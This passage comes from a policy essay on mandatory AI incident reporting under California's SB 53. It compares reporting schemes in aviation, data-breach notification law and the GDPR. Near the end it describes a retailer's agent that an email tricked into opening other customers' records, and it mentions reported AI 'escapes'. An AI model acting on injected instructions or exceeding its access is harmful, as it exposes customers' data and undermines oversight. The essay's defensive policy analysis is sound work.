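The economic argument for mandatory reporting is that a report mostly benefits other people. If the email that fooled the retailer's agent also works on a hundred other shops' agents, a prompt warning could protect them all. The retailer faces embarrassment and legal fees and gains almost nothing, so it will tend to report too little if reporting is voluntary. SB 53 also has a political purpose. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. Incident reports are one way for lawmakers to get evidence sooner.

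Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the policy report that preceded SB 53 suggested that the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

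That system is voluntary, so its success is better evidence for protecting people who report than for requiring reports. The EU does both. Since 2015 it has required pilots, engineers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours, and has limited how employers and authorities may use the reports against them. Flying has become much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

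The evidence on accountability comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. States adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare identity theft before and after adoption. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent on average. The effect is modest, but a notice costs little compared with what a victim may lose. The result is much less direct evidence for confidential reports to a government office, because these laws required companies to tell the victims.

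Companies object that a report can be used against them in court. The Code partly addresses this by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and California exempts reports from public-records requests. Neither measure stops an injured customer from suing over the same facts, and neither should. A stronger protection would, as in aviation, reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own mistake and keep the full penalty for one that hides it.

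A second problem is that regulators receive too many reports, including unnecessary ones. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, the British data protection authority received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned breaches that turned out not to need reporting. By 2025, the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day across Europe, or about 160,000 a year. No office can investigate that many in depth. Regulators can reduce the load by asking for a short first report and requiring a long one only for serious cases, as the Code does in part.

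Raising the threshold also reduces the number of unimportant reports, but it excludes near misses, which the aviation industry learns most from. Under California's law, for example, the state's office is unlikely to be overwhelmed by reports of fatal incidents, but it may hear nothing about the escapes that worry the governor. It would probably be better to require reports of serious harm and of any theft of frontier weights, whether or not anyone was injured, and to provide a protected voluntary channel for other incidents.

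The most serious security objection to mandatory reporting concerns unpatched vulnerabilities. In an October 2023 open letter on the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned that reports of these flaws would give governments a collection that spies could steal or misuse. Under the final law, national response teams may delay sharing a report if there are good security reasons, but the manufacturer must still send its first warning within 24 hours.

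Aviation can't settle this point, because publishing an engine fault doesn't help a criminal break other engines, whereas a working prompt injection can be copied in seconds. But a regulator rarely needs the prompt's text to warn others. For the retailer's leak, the regulator would need to know only that an email made an agent open other customers' records because the login check was missing.

### What regulators have published

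Regulators have published very little about AI incidents so far. In California, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do so from 1 January 2028. Neither report may include information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since few companies train frontier models, readers could guess which company a detailed description refers to, so the offices may decide to leave out the most useful details. The governor's figure of "dozens" of escapes doesn't show how many of them developers reported.

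ENISA has published yearly summaries of serious telecom outages for more than a decade. The summaries give the causes and the number of users affected without identifying the companies, and have repeatedly shown that technical failures cause more outages than attacks do. A regulator could publish similar figures for AI incidents, showing how many involved an injection, how many involved an agent with more access than it needed, and how long each took to detect. The retailer could use these figures to check whether its own list of threats matches what happens to other companies.
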